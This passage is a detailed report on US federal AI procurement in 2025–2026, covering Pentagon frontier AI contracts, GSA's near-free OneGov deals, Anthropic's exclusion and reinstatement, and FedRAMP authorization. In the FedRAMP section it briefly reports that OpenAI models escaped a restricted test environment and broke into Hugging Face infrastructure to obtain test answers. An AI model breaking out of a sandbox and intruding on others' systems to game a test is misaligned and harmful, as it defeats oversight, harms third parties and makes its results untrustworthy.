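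Under the agreements, the companies were to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The possible uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to combat. The Pentagon hoped that working together would let the companies refine their models for problems in areas such as cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". It later added items to the list of what it was buying, but the government blacked out the descriptions of those items.

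All four agreements also called for the Pentagon and the companies to exchange information. The companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats, the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, and sets of test questions based on military uses. In return, they would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading. Google was also to tell the Pentagon how adversaries use AI and lead seminars on using AI responsibly. Some of these briefings would be classified.

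These terms could be worth more to a company than the initial $2 million. A supplier that knows what the Pentagon plans to buy and which test questions it cares about can prepare its next model accordingly, while companies outside the program have to guess. But the contract describes what the Pentagon could share, and The Intercept doesn't report how much the Pentagon did share.

The agreements also called for tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis and decide what they would do at each stage. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to take part alongside Pentagon staff. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the documents appeared to be the first to detail how closely the companies and the Pentagon were working together. She said the engineers were helping to build systems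 for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The passages The Intercept quotes support her point that they were working closely, but are too general to confirm that the 2025 prototypes included targeting systems.

### Paying companies to forecast risk

One clause in the papers comes closest to connecting safety expertise with a purchase. Under it, the companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting what dangers future models might bring and imagining how someone could exploit them. The contracts justify buying this from AI developers on the grounds that "Frontier AI labs have advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". They also state that the companies can help the Pentagon understand the risks of upcoming models, so that it can reduce those risks and "avoid strategic surprise".

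The clause is stronger evidence than CDAO's public praise for the companies' work on risk, because an agency can praise a new partner in a press release without committing to anything. The clause makes safety expertise part of what the Pentagon was paying for and explains why the Pentagon thought the companies had it. Still, the agreements have a fixed price for a whole package of work, and The Intercept doesn't report a separate price for the forecasts or whether any company delivered one.

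A company can develop this skill without giving the government access to a model. Anthropic and OpenAI probably gained some of theirs through work like the nuclear project and the 2024 evaluations, but they also tested models on their own, as did their competitors. The passages that The Intercept quotes describe the companies as knowing how to predict risks and don't mention government testing. The clause therefore supports the idea that the Pentagon can value a reputation for safety expertise, but it doesn't show that signing a testing agreement helped a company win a contract.

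The clause also can't explain why one company won and another didn't, because its wording covers frontier AI companies in general. The Intercept says the information-sharing and tabletop terms appear in each of the four contracts, but it attributes this clause only to "the contracts." CDAO most likely used one set of terms for all four companies, since the agreements have consecutive numbers, identical ceilings and identical initial payments. If so, CDAO credited xAI with the same advanced skill as Anthropic, although only Anthropic had a public record of government testing. At most, the clause helps explain why CDAO went directly to frontier model developers instead of to a traditional defense contractor that could have built software on top of their models.

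Khlaaf objects to the whole arrangement and would prefer independent assessments. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have stressed dangers that suit them, such as an AI arms race. Her point about incentives is good, since a forecast that foreign rivals will soon have dangerous AI is also an argument for buying more AI at home. But the Pentagon has good reason to ask developers, who know things about their unreleased models that no outsider does, though relying on their answers alone would be dangerous. The Commerce Department's testing center could check some of the companies' claims about existing models, but it can't test future ones.

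### The disputed text on "minimal refusal rates"

Another passage in the released papers led to a dispute over what OpenAI had agreed to. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that an expanded version of the company's agreement, numbered P00003, required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of P00003.

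OpenAI says it has never agreed to such language. According to its spokesperson, the wording came from an early Pentagon draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the department removed it before the two sides signed. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase doesn't appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This denial is narrower because it doesn't cover contracts that are no longer in force.

The government's handling of the document made the matter harder to settle. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the pages it received had a draft label. A Justice Department lawyer who was representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that answer. Days after that, the lawyer said that it wasn't the final version and that the correct one would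 follow, without giving a date. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave The Intercept the full contract when it asked. (The Intercept has a separate copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which it discloses in its reporting.)

OpenAI's own account shows that the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse, but the released text doesn't specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind. Khlaaf thinks the Pentagon was probably asking for a model with few or no safeguards. It may instead have wanted only a model that wouldn't refuse legitimate military work, as commercial models can when the work involves weapons or secret documents. Anthropic had already advertised that Claude Gov refused less often when handling classified material.

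Neither side has published the contract that would show whether OpenAI ever accepted the wording. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed the version of its agreement that covers classified networks. That version has a section under the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out all of the section's text.

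## Civilian agency deals under OneGov, 2025 and 2026

On August 5, 2025, three weeks after the Pentagon announced the last of its four frontier AI contracts, GSA added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalog of vetted sellers. By late November, GSA and five companies had also negotiated OneGov offers that let a whole federal agency use an AI product for a dollar or less. GSA did not mention a testing agreement in any of its announcements of these offers, and three of the five companies had not announced one at the time.

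### What GSA checked before listing the products

The listing spared agencies months of negotiating their own terms for AI tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025).

GSA said little about how it had judged the three products. Its announcement quoted Josh Gruenbaum, then head of its purchasing arm, as saying the agency was "focused on models that prioritize truthfulness, accuracy, transparency, and freedom from ideological bias". These priorities were White House policy for all federal AI purchases, and the announcement describes no test of whether these models met them. GSA officials also said they had vetted the systems for performance and security, according to CDO Magazine's *US Adds OpenAI, Google, Anthropic to Approved Federal AI Vendor List* (2025), but the announcement doesn't describe the vetting.

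GSA already had some experience with the models. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that in March 2025 the agency gave its staff a chatbot, GSAi, that offered models from all three companies. Several months of office use would have taught officials a good deal about how well the models write and summarize, but little about the models' ability to help with hacking or biological weapons, which the AI Safety Institute had examined in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking FedRAMP security authorization and were reaching agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services in the meantime.

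GSA invited other approved AI providers to apply for a listing if they were committed to responsible use and federal standards. It didn't ask them to let the government test their models for dangerous abilities.

### Offers for a dollar or less

GSA launched OneGov in April 2025 to standardize prices and terms for software, and its early offers came from established suppliers such as Adobe, Salesforce and Oracle, according to MeriTalk. The AI deals began about four months after the launch.

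OpenAI made the first near-free AI offer, and four other companies followed. The table compares the terms in GSA's 2025 announcements with those on its list of November 25, 2026.

| Company and product | 2025 price | Length of the 2025 offer | Who could buy in 2025 | Offer in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | One year, plus 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models | Federal agencies | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
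| Anthropic: Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 per agency | Up to one year | All three branches of the federal government | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Google: Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | "Through 2026" | Federal agencies | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| xAI: Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | $0.42 per agency | 18 months, to March 2027 | Federal agencies | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |
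| Perplexity: Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | 18 months | Federal agencies | $0.25 per agency until March 2027 |

GSA announced that each participating agency would pay $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise under OpenAI's offer, no matter how many people worked there. OpenAI also supplied training and a forum for government users.

Anthropic matched the price and extended its offer to Congress and the courts. GSA noted that those two branches would have to approve the arrangement and buy through their own contracts. A later press report, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026), gives the price as $1 per user, which would cost a department with 50,000 users $50,000 instead of $1. GSA's 2025 announcement gives it as $1 per agency. Anthropic may have changed the unit when it extended the offer, or the article may be wrong.

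GSA (2025) said an agency would get Google's Gemini models for 47 cents, along with Google's search, image and video tools, the NotebookLM research assistant and ready-made AI agents. Google had already cut the price of its Workspace office software by 71% for federal agencies, so some customers could add Gemini to products they already used.

xAI's offer was the longest GSA had made for an AI product up to then, and the company promised engineers to help agencies set Grok up. But GSA described versions of Grok that met federal cloud security standards only as an upgrade. Perplexity's was the first of these offers that an agency could order directly from the AI company, according to GSA (2025). (The $1 Claude offer, by contrast, was available only through the reseller Carahsoft.) Perplexity's product runs models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own, so Perplexity was competing with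 those two companies while also giving agencies another way to use their models.

These deals are evidence on whether testing helped companies win business, because GSA gave much the same terms to companies with and without testing agreements. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had announced testing agreements by then, yet xAI and Perplexity got longer deals. GSA also publicly encouraged other American AI companies to follow OpenAI's lead, which suggests that the main requirement was being willing to sell at a very low price.

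The contracts could contain conditions that GSA's press releases leave out. But a general requirement to have a testing agreement would have excluded Google, xAI and Perplexity, unless all three had unannounced agreements.

### GSA drops Claude and takes it back

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop its limits on Pentagon use of Claude. The same day, GSA removed Anthropic from the schedule and from USAi, GSA's model-comparison platform. Gruenbaum said GSA had also terminated the company's OneGov deal, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

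In its statement, GSA did not cite a security flaw, a poor test result or a problem with the product. Its administrator, Edward Forst, said AI for the government "demands alignment, trust, and a willingness to make hard calls", and that GSA would work with companies "who fit the bill". GSA was carrying out a presidential order, so its purchasing staff may have had no view of Claude's quality.

Several civilian agencies were using Claude by then. Axios reported that it was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people, and that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used it to help plan a Mars rover's drive. The Office of Personnel Management had listed a Claude pilot the year before. Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump's directive* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to remove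 Anthropic's products from his department.

Anthropic sued, and on March 26 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) required the government to report on its compliance by April 6. The order restored the situation that existed before the directive but left agencies free to take any lawful step they could have taken then.

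GSA (2026) withdrew its February announcement on April 3. It said it would put Anthropic back on the schedule, offer Claude in its internal chatbot and make the models available again in services it runs for others. Swift (2026) reported in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* that by April 6, federal workers who had lost access to Claude for Government were receiving notices that they could log back in. GSA didn't mention the OneGov deal that Gruenbaum had called terminated in its April statement, but the $1 offer was in force again by August at the latest.

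GSA therefore officially excluded Claude for five weeks. Anthropic couldn't sell through the schedule during that time, even though its testing agreement was 18 months old, while xAI and Google could sell without any announced agreement. Cooperation with government testers didn't protect Anthropic from a political decision, and it doesn't seem to have contributed to Claude's return, which GSA attributed to the court order.

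GSA's next agreement with Anthropic, in October 2026, is better evidence of what the agency wanted. The injunction had barred the government from enforcing the directive, but restoring the old arrangement didn't require GSA to negotiate a new one. GSA negotiated one that would run until 2029, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court.

### From flat fees to payment by use

The near-free offers were always temporary. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he didn't expect renewals to cost $1. He expected the companies to propose prices based on how much agencies had used their products (FedScoop, *OneGov AI deals are ending*, 2026).

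The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offers were all due to end on September 30, 2026, and as of August GSA hadn't said what would replace them. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said some technology companies had agreed to extensions and others were preparing new offers. She also said prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026).

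OpenAI reached a new agreement first. On September 10, GSA announced a 50% discount on tokens, the units of text, often words or parts of words, that AI companies use to measure and bill for both requests and answers. The agreement took effect on October 1, 2026 and runs through the end of 2028. It has no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment. State, local and tribal governments can also use it.

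*OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI separately waived its usual license fee of $15 per user per month. The waiver saves an agency with 10,000 users $1.8 million a year. OpenAI also halved the price of some access to Daybreak, its cybersecurity platform.

Anthropic first extended its $1 offer by a month, to October 31. On October 27 it announced a 40% discount on Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and its API, which lets an agency's own software use Claude. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude* (2026) says this offer also covers state, local, tribal and territorial governments and has no minimum spend. GSA currently lists the offer's end date as January 2029, a month after OpenAI's. The percentages don't show which company is cheaper, because each discount applies to that company's own prices and models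 can use different numbers of tokens for the same job.

Google kept its flat price for Gemini by extending the offer twice. GSA had described the offer in 2025 as valid "through 2026", which may have meant the fiscal year, since press reports gave the end date as September 30. Google extended it to November 15 and then to February 28, 2027, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). GSA posted the second extension two days after the first ran out, so an agency that relied on Gemini could have reached the deadline without public confirmation that its price would last.

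GSA presents payment by use as the natural next stage. Laura Stanton, then acting head of its purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try AI before committing to a long purchase and were now building it into regular work. Under a flat fee, a company loses money when staff use its model heavily. The new deals shift that risk to the agencies by charging per token, so an agency's bill rises with use. GSA called OpenAI's new pricing "stable", although its announcement gives a percentage discount and no price per token.

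Gartner has warned that this kind of pricing makes costs hard to predict, partly because suppliers are unclear about how they count and bill tokens (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, warned that a small group of heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the bill. GSA recommends that agencies set limits on use. These limits may save money but restrict the employees who get the most from the tool.

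GSA has also started charging for USAi, which was free at first. Agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of the models they use.

The announcements of the new OpenAI and Anthropic deals don't mention testing agreements either. That omission tells us less than it did in 2025, because Google and xAI had also signed agreements by then. GSA now has some testing terms of its own. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that a contract clause that became mandatory for new AI contracts on October 19, 2026 lets the government ask for testing documents and evaluate models itself, including for "unsolicited ideological content". A company can grant the government these rights as a buyer without working with CAISI.

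### How much agencies use the products and how much they save

Smeltzer said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI offers, making the technology available to about 3.4 million people. In September, GSA put the figure at roughly 3.5 million federal employees. Both figures count everyone with access to a product, whether or not they used it.

OpenAI's figure has a similar problem. A spokesperson said in August 2026 that the company had over one million users across federal, state and local government. A month later, OpenAI said over one million government employees had access to ChatGPT. Employees with access don't necessarily use it, so the number who regularly use ChatGPT at work could be well below a million.

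Anthropic says that about 500 federal, state and local organizations now use Claude, that use across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year, and that weekly users of Claude for Government rose about eightfold between February and October 2026. It doesn't give the starting numbers, so the large multiples could come from a small base. It also doesn't say when in February it started counting. If it started after the February 27 directive, when agencies were already dropping Claude, the eightfold increase would partly reflect users regaining access. Even so, the figures suggest that the five-week exclusion did no lasting damage to Anthropic's civilian business.

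Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) provides independent evidence of growing demand. It counted new federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions, finding 489 for January 2022 to September 2023 and 1,743 for September 2023 to March 2026. The monthly rate more than doubled, from about 24 contracts to about 58. The count covers all federal contracts and doesn't separate out growth from civilian agencies or OneGov.

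GSA's savings figures are the hardest to interpret. In September 2026, GSA said that OneGov had saved the government about $1.68 billion, including about $1.4 billion from AI deals. The AI savings equal about $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access. GSA doesn't explain in its announcement what it compared the prices with. If it used the companies' normal commercial prices, the total counts discounts on products that many agencies would never have bought at full price. Anthropic's estimate that its new discount will save the government $1 billion has the same weakness, and the company doesn't say who made it or how.

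If each of the 120 orders covered one agency at the advertised price, the companies earned at most about $120 in fees. But some agencies used the OneGov offers as a starting point to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA, according to Smeltzer. Geoffrey Sage, a procurement official at NASA, said that OneGov had been "tremendous in order to really prove value".

The cheap OneGov deals could plausibly lead to real revenue, regardless of safety testing. Employees try a product for almost nothing, managers see which tasks it helps with, and the agency then has a reason to pay. GSA hasn't published how many agencies went on to sign larger contracts or with which companies.

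### Smaller companies

The strongest public challenge to the deals came from Ask Sage, a smaller company that helps organizations use AI from different suppliers. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, was formerly the Air Force's chief software officer. In August 2025, the company filed two protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements with the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reports that the company also protested the Google deal after GSA announced it.

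Ask Sage argued that the agreements avoided the competition that federal law requires, broke the rules on pricing commercial products, didn't meet federal security requirements and would tie agencies to their suppliers. Chaillan's practical complaint, quoted in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025), was that these were one-year deals "with no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five". The fall 2026 deals partly addressed this complaint by setting discounts for more than two years, but agencies learned the terms only after a year of nearly free use.

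GAO dismissed Ask Sage's protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals in December 2025 because it considered Ask Sage a supplier to Carahsoft, and a supplier generally can't protest a change to the main company's contract, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). Ask Sage sold its products under the same Carahsoft schedule contract as OpenAI and Anthropic. Chaillan said the government was using "exploitative loopholes" to get around proper competition.

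The dismissals don't settle his main argument, which is about whether a $1 price is fair competition. Selling through Carahsoft, a reseller, let Ask Sage into the federal catalog without a schedule contract of its own. But the dismissals show that this arrangement also left it with no right to object when larger companies on the same Carahsoft contract cut their prices to almost nothing.

Companies other than the largest AI developers have since joined OneGov. CORAS, which sells software agents for reports and paperwork, offers discounts of 40% to 80% until September 30, 2027, according to GSA. In October 2026, (US)AI, a Maryland company unrelated to GSA's similarly named USAi platform, became the first small business with a direct OneGov contract. Konkel (2026) reports in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that the company's discounts run to September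 30, 2028.

GSA hasn't closed the program to newcomers, although it took about 18 months to sign its first direct contract with a small business. These firms also sell something different from the general-purpose assistants in the near-free deals. CORAS, for example, offers tools for particular office tasks. A small company selling a general assistant in 2025 would have had to compete with five products that each cost an agency a dollar or less, and few could have afforded to do that for a year.

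## FedRAMP security authorizations for AI services

Before a cloud product can be used on government computers, its supplier has to go through FedRAMP, GSA's security program, even if the product is already in GSA's catalog. The requirement covers the major AI assistants, which run in the cloud. FedScoop has suggested that FedRAMP approval may be the biggest hurdle to selling to the US government. Since August 2025, some AI companies have had a faster route to approval.

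### How a service gets authorized

FedRAMP, which began in 2011, lets agencies share one security review of a cloud service instead of each doing their own. On the traditional route, known as Rev5, a company first finds an agency that wants its product and will sponsor it. The company sets up security controls, such as rules for who can log in and how the service encrypts data, and documents how it meets each one. An independent assessor checks the controls, and government reviewers examine the results. If the service passes, FedRAMP lists it in a public marketplace and other agencies can reuse the paperwork.

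Each agency still decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if so, issues an "authorization to operate". FedRAMP now calls its own approval a "certification" to avoid confusion between the two, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. An agency can also approve a product without waiting for FedRAMP.

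The amount of work an authorization takes depends on how much harm a breach could do. At the Low level the harm would be limited, at Moderate it would be serious, and at High it would be severe or catastrophic. High requires more than 400 controls. All three levels are for unclassified information. Under the 2026 rules, Low became Class B, Moderate became Class C and High became Class D. FedRAMP also added Class A, an entry level for companies that plan to move to a higher class.

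A FedRAMP authorization is weaker evidence of good security than it sounds. The company under review pays its own assessor, which Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, calls a conflict of interest. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, report that FedRAMP authorized a large Microsoft product that its reviewers doubted, even though Microsoft had never fully explained how it protects sensitive data moving between servers.

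### The faster process

The old route to FedRAMP authorization was slow. By mid-2024, the program had authorized fewer than 350 services in ten years (FedRAMP, 2025). It had averaged fewer than 50 a year over the previous five years, and more than 75 services that already had an agency's approval were waiting for its review.

In March 2025, GSA announced a replacement authorization process called FedRAMP 20x. Companies show that they meet a set of Key Security Indicators, which are measurable security outcomes, instead of writing a long description of each control. Their own software checks this automatically as far as possible, and they don't need a sponsoring agency.

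FedRAMP piloted this at the Low level first. Anyone could apply, and FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete applications between May 30 and August 18, 2025. The first approvals came in late July. FedRAMP had not expected so many applications and reviewed only 13 during the pilot. A government shutdown from October 1 to November 13 added to the delay.

The Moderate pilot, which ran from November 2025 to March 2026, was much less open. FedRAMP accepted only companies that had passed the Low pilot, AI services with priority status, and a few tools it considered critical, such as compliance software.

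FedRAMP opened Class A to all applicants on August 3, 2026 and Classes B and C on August 31, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). It hasn't opened the High level yet, but FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* reports that a pilot is due in the first half of fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to March 2027). FedRAMP will stop accepting new certifications by the old route on June 11, 2027.

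FedRAMP's older authorization route also sped up. By July 2025, FedRAMP had completed 114 authorizations that fiscal year, more than double the previous year's total (GSA, 2025). The 20x pilot had produced only four by then, so most of the early improvement came from outside the pilot.

### Priority for AI services

On August 18, 2025, the day the Low pilot closed to new applicants, FedRAMP began giving priority to conversational AI services for federal workers. FedRAMP (2025) set five conditions, and a service had to meet all of them:

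- It has features that large organizations need, such as single sign-on, access controls based on a user's role, and live usage data.
- It keeps customers' data separate, and nothing a model learns from that data leaves the customer's environment without permission.
- At least five of the 24 large agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act want it, or the CIO Council, a group of agency technology chiefs, recommends it.
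- Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule.
- The company can meet the 20x requirements within two months of being accepted.

A company with priority got extra help from FedRAMP staff and could apply at any time. It could also get into the Moderate pilot.

These conditions favored companies that already had a deal with GSA, though a OneGov discount wasn't a requirement. GSA had put ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the schedule 13 days earlier. A price of a dollar or less makes it easier to find five interested agencies, because an agency risks almost nothing by asking for the product. In FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*, several people said the low prices looked like an attempt to make agencies speed up their internal approvals.

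Knox Systems' *FedRAMP AI Prioritization* argues that the conditions rule out most applicants. Knox has a commercial interest in the subject, but it has a point, because a startup that no agency uses will struggle to show that five agencies want it. Between August 2025 and August 2026, if such a startup had missed the Low pilot, it could use the faster process only with AI priority or one of the critical tools.

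Still, a company could get priority without a long history of federal sales. Perplexity became the second company to get it, after OpenAI, and GSA (2025) announced this in November 2025 together with Perplexity's OneGov deal. Anthropic wasn't one of the first two, although it had been on the schedule since August. A good relationship with GSA seems to have mattered more than size.

### Who holds which authorization

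An AI company can get its own authorization or run its models inside a cloud service that already has one. With the second option it can reach agencies sooner, but it depends on the host. The main approvals and applications as of November 2026 were:

| Company and service | Level | Date | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini app and generative AI on Vertex AI | High | Announced March 2025 | Google's own, by the old route |
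| Google: Gemini for Government | Low | January 21, 2026 | Google's own, through 20x |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise and API | Moderate | April 27, 2026 | OpenAI's own, through the 20x pilot |
| OpenAI: API and Codex on GovCloud | High | By fall 2026 | Amazon's cloud |
| Anthropic: Claude on Vertex AI | High | April 2, 2025 | Google's cloud |
| Anthropic: Claude for Government | High | Partnership announced April 2025 | Palantir's authorized environment |
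| Anthropic: own application | None yet | First stage in November 2026 | 20x |
| xAI: Grok Enterprise for Government | None yet; seeking High | In process since April 2026 | Old route, with the Department of Agriculture as sponsor |
| Perplexity: Enterprise and API Platform | Low | February 1, 2026 | Perplexity's own, through 20x |
| Perplexity: Enterprise and API Platform | Moderate | Announced by early November 2026 | Perplexity's own, through 20x under the final rules |

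Google had the easiest start because it runs both the cloud and the model. According to Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview*, its cloud services have been certified since 2019 and are now at the High level, so Google could bring Gemini under an approval it already had. Gupta and Rison (2025) say in *Vertex AI Search and Generative AI on Vertex AI achieve FedRAMP High* that Google's Gemini assistants were the first of their kind to reach High.

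OpenAI had trouble finding a sponsor. It had talked to its first large federal customer, the US Agency for International Development, about helping with the review, but the administration largely shut that agency down in early 2025. AI priority removed the problem. OpenAI planned to finish at the Low level by early November but missed that date. In late December, GSA still expected the first three priority authorizations in January (*AI in action*, 2025). The federal government shutdown explains up to six weeks of the delay. OpenAI (2026) announced its Moderate authorization in April, eight months after the priority program began. For work at the High level, agencies still have to reach its models through Amazon's GovCloud, according to OpenAI. They can also host a version called ChatGPT Gov on Microsoft's Azure themselves.

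Perplexity moved faster, reaching Low about two and a half months after GSA announced its priority status. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that Perplexity then became the first company certified at Class C under the final 20x rules, which lets GSA and the Department of Agriculture use its product. OpenAI received its Class C certification during the pilot.

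Anthropic sells Claude at FedRAMP's High level without an authorization of its own. It calls Claude for Government "FedRAMP-High authorized", but the product runs inside Palantir's secure environment, according to Anthropic's *Claude for government*. Agencies can also get Claude at that level through Amazon's Bedrock service, and Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud’s Vertex AI* (2025) announced the same for Google's cloud. Claude Enterprise, the product on GSA's current list of discounts, isn't FedRAMP authorized, so an agency that needs FedRAMP protection has to choose Claude for Government or one of the cloud versions. On November 23, 2026, FedRAMP's marketplace listed Anthropic's own application as "not yet certified".

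xAI chose the hardest level and the old route. FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* cites an estimate by the accounting firm Schellman that the process could take a couple of years. That would run past the June 2027 cutoff for new certifications by the old route, so xAI may have to finish sooner or switch to 20x. Meanwhile the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Office of Personnel Management were already using Grok to varying degrees. They didn't have to wait for FedRAMP to finish.

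### Secure services and dangerous models

FedRAMP reviewers check whether a service protects the government's data, but unlike CAISI, they don't test its model for dangerous abilities. FedRAMP wrote in a draft policy that it "does not certify the nature or quality" of what a service does. Anthropic tells customers that its models aren't FedRAMP authorized because the program certifies cloud services and a model is only a software component.

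In 2024, FedRAMP considered using benchmarks to decide which generative AI services to review first. It dropped the idea in favor of model cards, documents that describe a product's intended uses and limits, according to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024). None of the five conditions for priority in 2025 concerned dangerous abilities or government testing.

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows that the two questions are separate. OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to their test (SC Media, *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies*, 2026). Weeks later, agencies could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, one of which had taken part in the attack, through the authorized version of ChatGPT Enterprise (Kelley, *OpenAI's advanced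 models have gone live for government use*, 2026). OpenAI had added the new models to a service that FedRAMP had already approved. FedRAMP's rules require companies to report significant changes, but they sort those changes by risk to the system's security or privacy.

FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded to the attack by saying that companies that can't fix dangerous flaws quickly shouldn't sell to federal agencies.

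A testing agreement does not count toward FedRAMP authorization. Perplexity reached the Moderate level without announcing a testing agreement, and Anthropic still had no authorization of its own more than two years after signing one.

### Is it easier for new suppliers?

The biggest change under FedRAMP 20x, at the Low and Moderate levels, is that a company no longer has to persuade an agency to sponsor a product the agency can't yet use. *FedRAMP for SaaS Startups*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate, says this did more for small suppliers than a decade of attempts to cut costs. By early November 2026, nearly 100 products had begun the 20x process.

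FedRAMP 20x is also faster, though it has not cut the timeline from months to weeks as GSA said it would. Perplexity came close, taking two and a half months at the Low level, but OpenAI took longer even with priority and extra help.

The effect on cost is harder to quantify. Elevate says 20x moves spending from paperwork to engineering, because a company no longer writes a security plan that could run to a thousand pages and must instead build systems that produce evidence automatically. That should suit a young software company better than an older one with hard-to-monitor systems. Class A lets companies reuse commercial security audits, according to Schellman's *Navigating CMMC and FedRAMP Together*, so they can start small and spend more once agencies show interest.

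The costs continue after approval. Companies must file quarterly reports, and at the High level they must make a first report of a serious incident within 15 minutes. Some have told FedRAMP that they lack the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. Small companies will find the costs hardest to cover, because they need much the same monitoring as large ones but have fewer customers to pay for it.

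FedRAMP authorization doesn't guarantee federal sales. Persona, which checks people's identities online, had its FedRAMP 20x authorization but no federal agency customers in June 2026, according to FedTech's *Why Pivot To Serve the Federal Government, and Why Now?* (2026).

The barrier to the most sensitive unclassified work has hardly changed. Until 20x opens at the High level, a new AI company has to find a sponsor, as xAI did, or run its models in someone else's authorized environment. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the obvious hosts, and all three sell their own AI models or assistants.

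## Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work in 2026

By the end of 2025, Anthropic had a testing agreement, a Top Secret facility clearance and one of the Pentagon's four frontier AI contracts. The Pentagon still designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, after it refused to agree that the military could use Claude for any lawful purpose. This legal finding lets the government exclude a supplier as a danger to its systems. The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. The company won one case and lost the other, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude.

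### The "any lawful use" policy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required the Pentagon to include the term "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. This term lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's usual policy forbids it. The strategy also redefined "responsible AI". *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Lee, Barna et al., 2026) explains that the Pentagon now uses the phrase for models with no "ideological 'tuning'" and no usage limits beyond those in statute. In a speech three days later, Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

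Under the strategy, Hegseth also wanted officials to spend less time evaluating and certifying AI systems, and he wanted the newest models within 30 days of their public release.

The Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic about its usage limits for months. In fall 2025, they began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military and civilian staff access to AI models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic that it would first have to drop all its usage limits.

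Anthropic had already loosened its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude a good deal. By January 2026, its policy for Pentagon users allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. During the talks, it agreed to give up most of the remaining limits but kept its bans on two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and fires on it without a human decision.

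### What each side argued

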